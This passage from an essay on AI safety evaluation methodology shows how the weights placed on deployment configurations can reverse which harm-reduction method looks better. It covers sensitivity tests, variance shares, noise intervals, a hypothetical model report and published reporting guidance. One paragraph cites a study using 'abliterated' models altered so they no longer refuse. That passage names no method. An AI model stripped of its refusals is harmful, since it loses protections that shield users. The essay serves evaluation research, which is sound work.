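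A result can pass the power-scaling test and still depend heavily on the prior. Power-scaling doesn't change a uniform prior, so an evaluator who used equal weights would find no sensitivity, even though the deployment weights reverse the verdict. It also leaves zero weights at zero and keeps the highest weight on the same configuration, so the evaluator can't learn from the test what happens if the designer picked the wrong best setting. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against repeatedly adjusting a prior until the warnings disappear, and they would sometimes keep a prior that the result is sensitive to if it deliberately expresses earlier knowledge. An evaluator with good logs should likewise keep the deployment weights and report the sensitivity.

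### Which part of the prior matters most

Real configurations combine many choices, and evaluators can't collect usage data on all of them. *Variance shares* help them decide where to start. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, describe the best-known kind, the *Sobol' index*. For a choice u, such as the system prompt, it is

S_u = Var(E[f | u]) / Var(f)

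For each value of u, the evaluator averages the score over everything else, then divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of the score. If this index is 0.8, u alone accounts for 80 per cent of the variance.

A small example shows how the prior enters. A method has a weak and a strong setting, and operators use either a plain or a strict system prompt. The reductions are:

| | Plain prompt | Strict prompt |
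|---|---|---|
| Weak setting | 10 | 20 |
| Strong setting | 30 | 40 |

Strength changes the reduction by 20 points and the prompt changes it by 10. With equal weights on the four combinations, strength contributes 100 to the variance and the prompt contributes 25, so their shares are 80 and 20 per cent. If 95 per cent of requests use the strong setting, with each prompt still equally common, strength contributes only 19 and the prompt still contributes 25. The prompt now has the larger share, 57 per cent to 43, although the four scores are the same.

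Hart and Gremaud cite earlier work in which a change of distribution reordered the indices in this way. Their method searches for a change in the distribution that has an especially large effect on an index, then recomputes all the indices by reweighting the existing runs. An evaluator can more simply compute the shares under each rival prior.

The index above misses interactions. One method described earlier removes 30 points when one of its two controls is low and the other high, and none when they match. With equal weights, the average is 15 points whichever way an operator sets the first control, so that control's index is zero, and so is the second's. The *total Sobol' index* includes interactions. It is the share of the variance that would remain if someone knew every choice except u, and here it is 1 for both controls.

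Van Rijn and Hutter ranked hyperparameters with functional ANOVA, which splits the variance in performance into contributions from single hyperparameters and from combinations of them. Their version defines these contributions under a uniform distribution over the ranges the researcher searched, so a wider range can make a hyperparameter look more important. They also point out that a hyperparameter can account for a large share of the variance even when the same value is best on nearly every dataset. Operators could then use that value as the default. In some of their preliminary experiments, fixing an important hyperparameter at a good default made it appear unimportant.

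Safety evaluations show the same dependence on what the evaluator includes. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) splits the variance in safety scores between the target model, an auditor model and a judge. The targets came in three sizes, each with a safety-trained version and an "abliterated" one, a version altered so that it no longer refuses. The target mattered most in every analysis. But the figures for the auditor and judge ranged from 0.25 to 0.73 depending on which targets were included, and rose when the analysis covered only safety-trained or only abliterated models. (These figures are partial η², which compare each factor's variance with the unexplained variance and need not add up to one.)

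To compare two methods, the evaluator should compute each choice's share of the variance in the difference between their scores. If a strict prompt adds 10 points to both methods, it may explain much of the variance in each method's score but can't affect which one is ahead. A choice with a small share can still change the ranking. Scaffolds explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in Gringras's study, yet reweighting them changed which of two models looked safer.

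### Noise from too few runs

If an evaluator combines measurement noise and uncertainty about the prior in one interval, readers can't tell whether more runs would help. The next table gives method A's average minus method B's, with 95 per cent intervals for measurement noise only. It assumes independent measurements with a standard deviation of 5 points for each method.

| Prior | A minus B | Interval, 20 runs per setting | Interval, 80 runs per setting |
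|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.2 | −5.3 to −3.9 |
| Designer's | −1.2 | −2.7 to 0.3 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Deployment | 12.05 | 9.8 to 14.3 | 10.9 to 13.2 |

Someone who holds the designer's prior can't be confident that B is ahead with 20 runs per setting, but can be with 80. The extra runs don't bring the three rows closer together, though. Merging the first set of intervals into "−6.0 to 14.3" would make the experiment look too small, when the problem is that nobody has established how often operators use setting 3.

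Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate the distinction with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets designed to look different on a graph while giving nearly the same fitted line. The slope is 0.5 and the p-value 0.002 in all four, so the p-value does not distinguish slopes that depend on the mix of data points from those that don't. The s-values are 0.47 and 0.63 for the first two datasets, where changing the mix could remove the slope entirely, and 0 for the other two, where no reweighting could.

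Measurement noise also makes the tipping point uncertain. With 20 runs per setting, the 95 per cent interval around the 34 per cent threshold is about 29 to 38 per cent. The earlier log of 20 harmful requests gave an interval of 48 to 85 per cent for setting 3's share. The two intervals don't overlap, so even this small log favours method A, if its requests are typical.

Repeating the same measurement isn't always the best way to reduce noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyses safety ratings of 141 replies from four language models and finds that the choice of judge model contributes the most variance. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repetitions of each rating cost 120 times as much and gained only another 5 per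 cent. (Neither design corrects a bias that the judges share.)

### A model report

In the hypothetical report below, a company tries both methods with its operators before choosing one. The operators set the strength themselves, and the company logs the setting in use when each of 200 harmful requests arrives.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To choose the method that prevents more harmful replies to ordinary users. Attackers need a separate test. |
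| Configuration space | Strength settings 1 to 5, with the model, system prompt and temperature that the product uses. |
| Main prior | 5, 10, 70, 10 and 5 per cent on settings 1 to 5, for both methods. |
| Reason for it | These are the shares in the trial log. The company registered them before scoring either method. |
| Runs | 100 per method, 20 at each setting. They are worth 39 under the main prior. No setting with weight lacks runs. |
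| Result under the main prior | A 29.25, B 17.2. A leads by 12.05 points (9.8 to 14.3, from measurement noise alone). |
| Result under the uniform prior | A 11.0, B 15.6. B leads by 4.6 points (3.2 to 6.0). |
| Result under the designer's prior | A 15.0, B 16.2. B leads by 1.2 points (from 2.7 ahead to 0.3 behind). |
| Worst and best settings | A removes 2 points at setting 1 and 40 at setting 3. B removes 14 at settings 1 and 5, and 18 at setting 3. |
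| Tipping point | B overtakes A if setting 3's share falls below about 34 per cent (29 to 38, from measurement noise). The log gives 70 per cent (63 to 76). |
| Conclusion | Method A prevents more harm than method B as long as more than about 34 per cent of harmful requests arrive at setting 3. |

Readers can apply other weights to the raw table. Each reduction is a mean of 20 runs, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±2.2 points.

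| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the log | 10 | 20 | 140 | 20 | 10 |
| Method A, reduction | 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 3 |
| Method B, reduction | 14 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 14 |

An operator who runs setting 4 can see that B is better for them, despite the conclusion. The form also makes it easy to find its weakest assumption, that operators would choose the same strengths with either method. If the trial showed otherwise, the company should enter a separate prior for each method.

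### How published guidance compares

The form's main source is Bayesian statistics. In *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, Kruschke (2021) asks researchers to justify their prior, show how the results change under other priors, say whether any decision changes, and post the data and code. He also recommends reporting the lowest prior probability at which a hypothesis would be accepted. If the data favour a hypothesis by 10 to 1 and a researcher will accept it only at a probability of 95 per cent, the report should state that its prior probability must be at least 65.5 per cent. Readers can then judge whether their own prior would have been that high.

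Kruschke recognises that nobody can test every prior. In his worked example, 27 constants define the prior, so trying three values of each would take about 7.6 trillion analyses. He advises choosing the alternatives that matter to the theory or would answer a reasonable sceptic. In the model report, a supporter of method B would probably ask for the uniform and designer's priors, so both belong in it. *Multibridge*, which describes software for testing hypotheses, recommends registering these alternatives along with the main prior. Otherwise an author could pick only alternatives that support the preferred result.

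Researchers often do not test how their priors affect their results. Kruschke cites a review of 99 articles, of which 87.9 per cent omitted this test. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* found it in only 11 of 37 articles on mid-stage drug trials. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends it only "where feasible". For a prior over configurations, the test is nearly always feasible, because the evaluator only has to reweight a table of results.

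The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, an international group of government bodies that test AI systems, asks for different information in its guidance for AI evaluations. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the purpose and context of use, the method, the system's settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. A real version of the model report should add who ran the tests, what they stood to gain, and how far people checked the judge's verdicts.

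The advice does not cover the weights on configurations. It treats settings such as temperature and the system prompt as facts to disclose. Its example of a confidence interval, 74 to 89 per cent for a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, accounts for variation across similar sets of questions but not across settings. A developer could follow the advice by reporting method A's 40-point reduction at setting 3, with an interval and a warning that other settings may give other results. Readers would not know that the reduction is 6 points or less at every other setting.

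AAIMES Network also advises evaluators to withhold details that would help attackers, which limits how much of a raw table they can publish. The table for methods A and B is harmless, but a table of the exact prompts that defeat each method would show attackers what to use. Evaluators can replace each prompt with a label and a broad category, and give the full text only to trusted reviewers. Readers could still reweight the categories, but they would have to rely on the reviewers to check that each prompt is in the right category.
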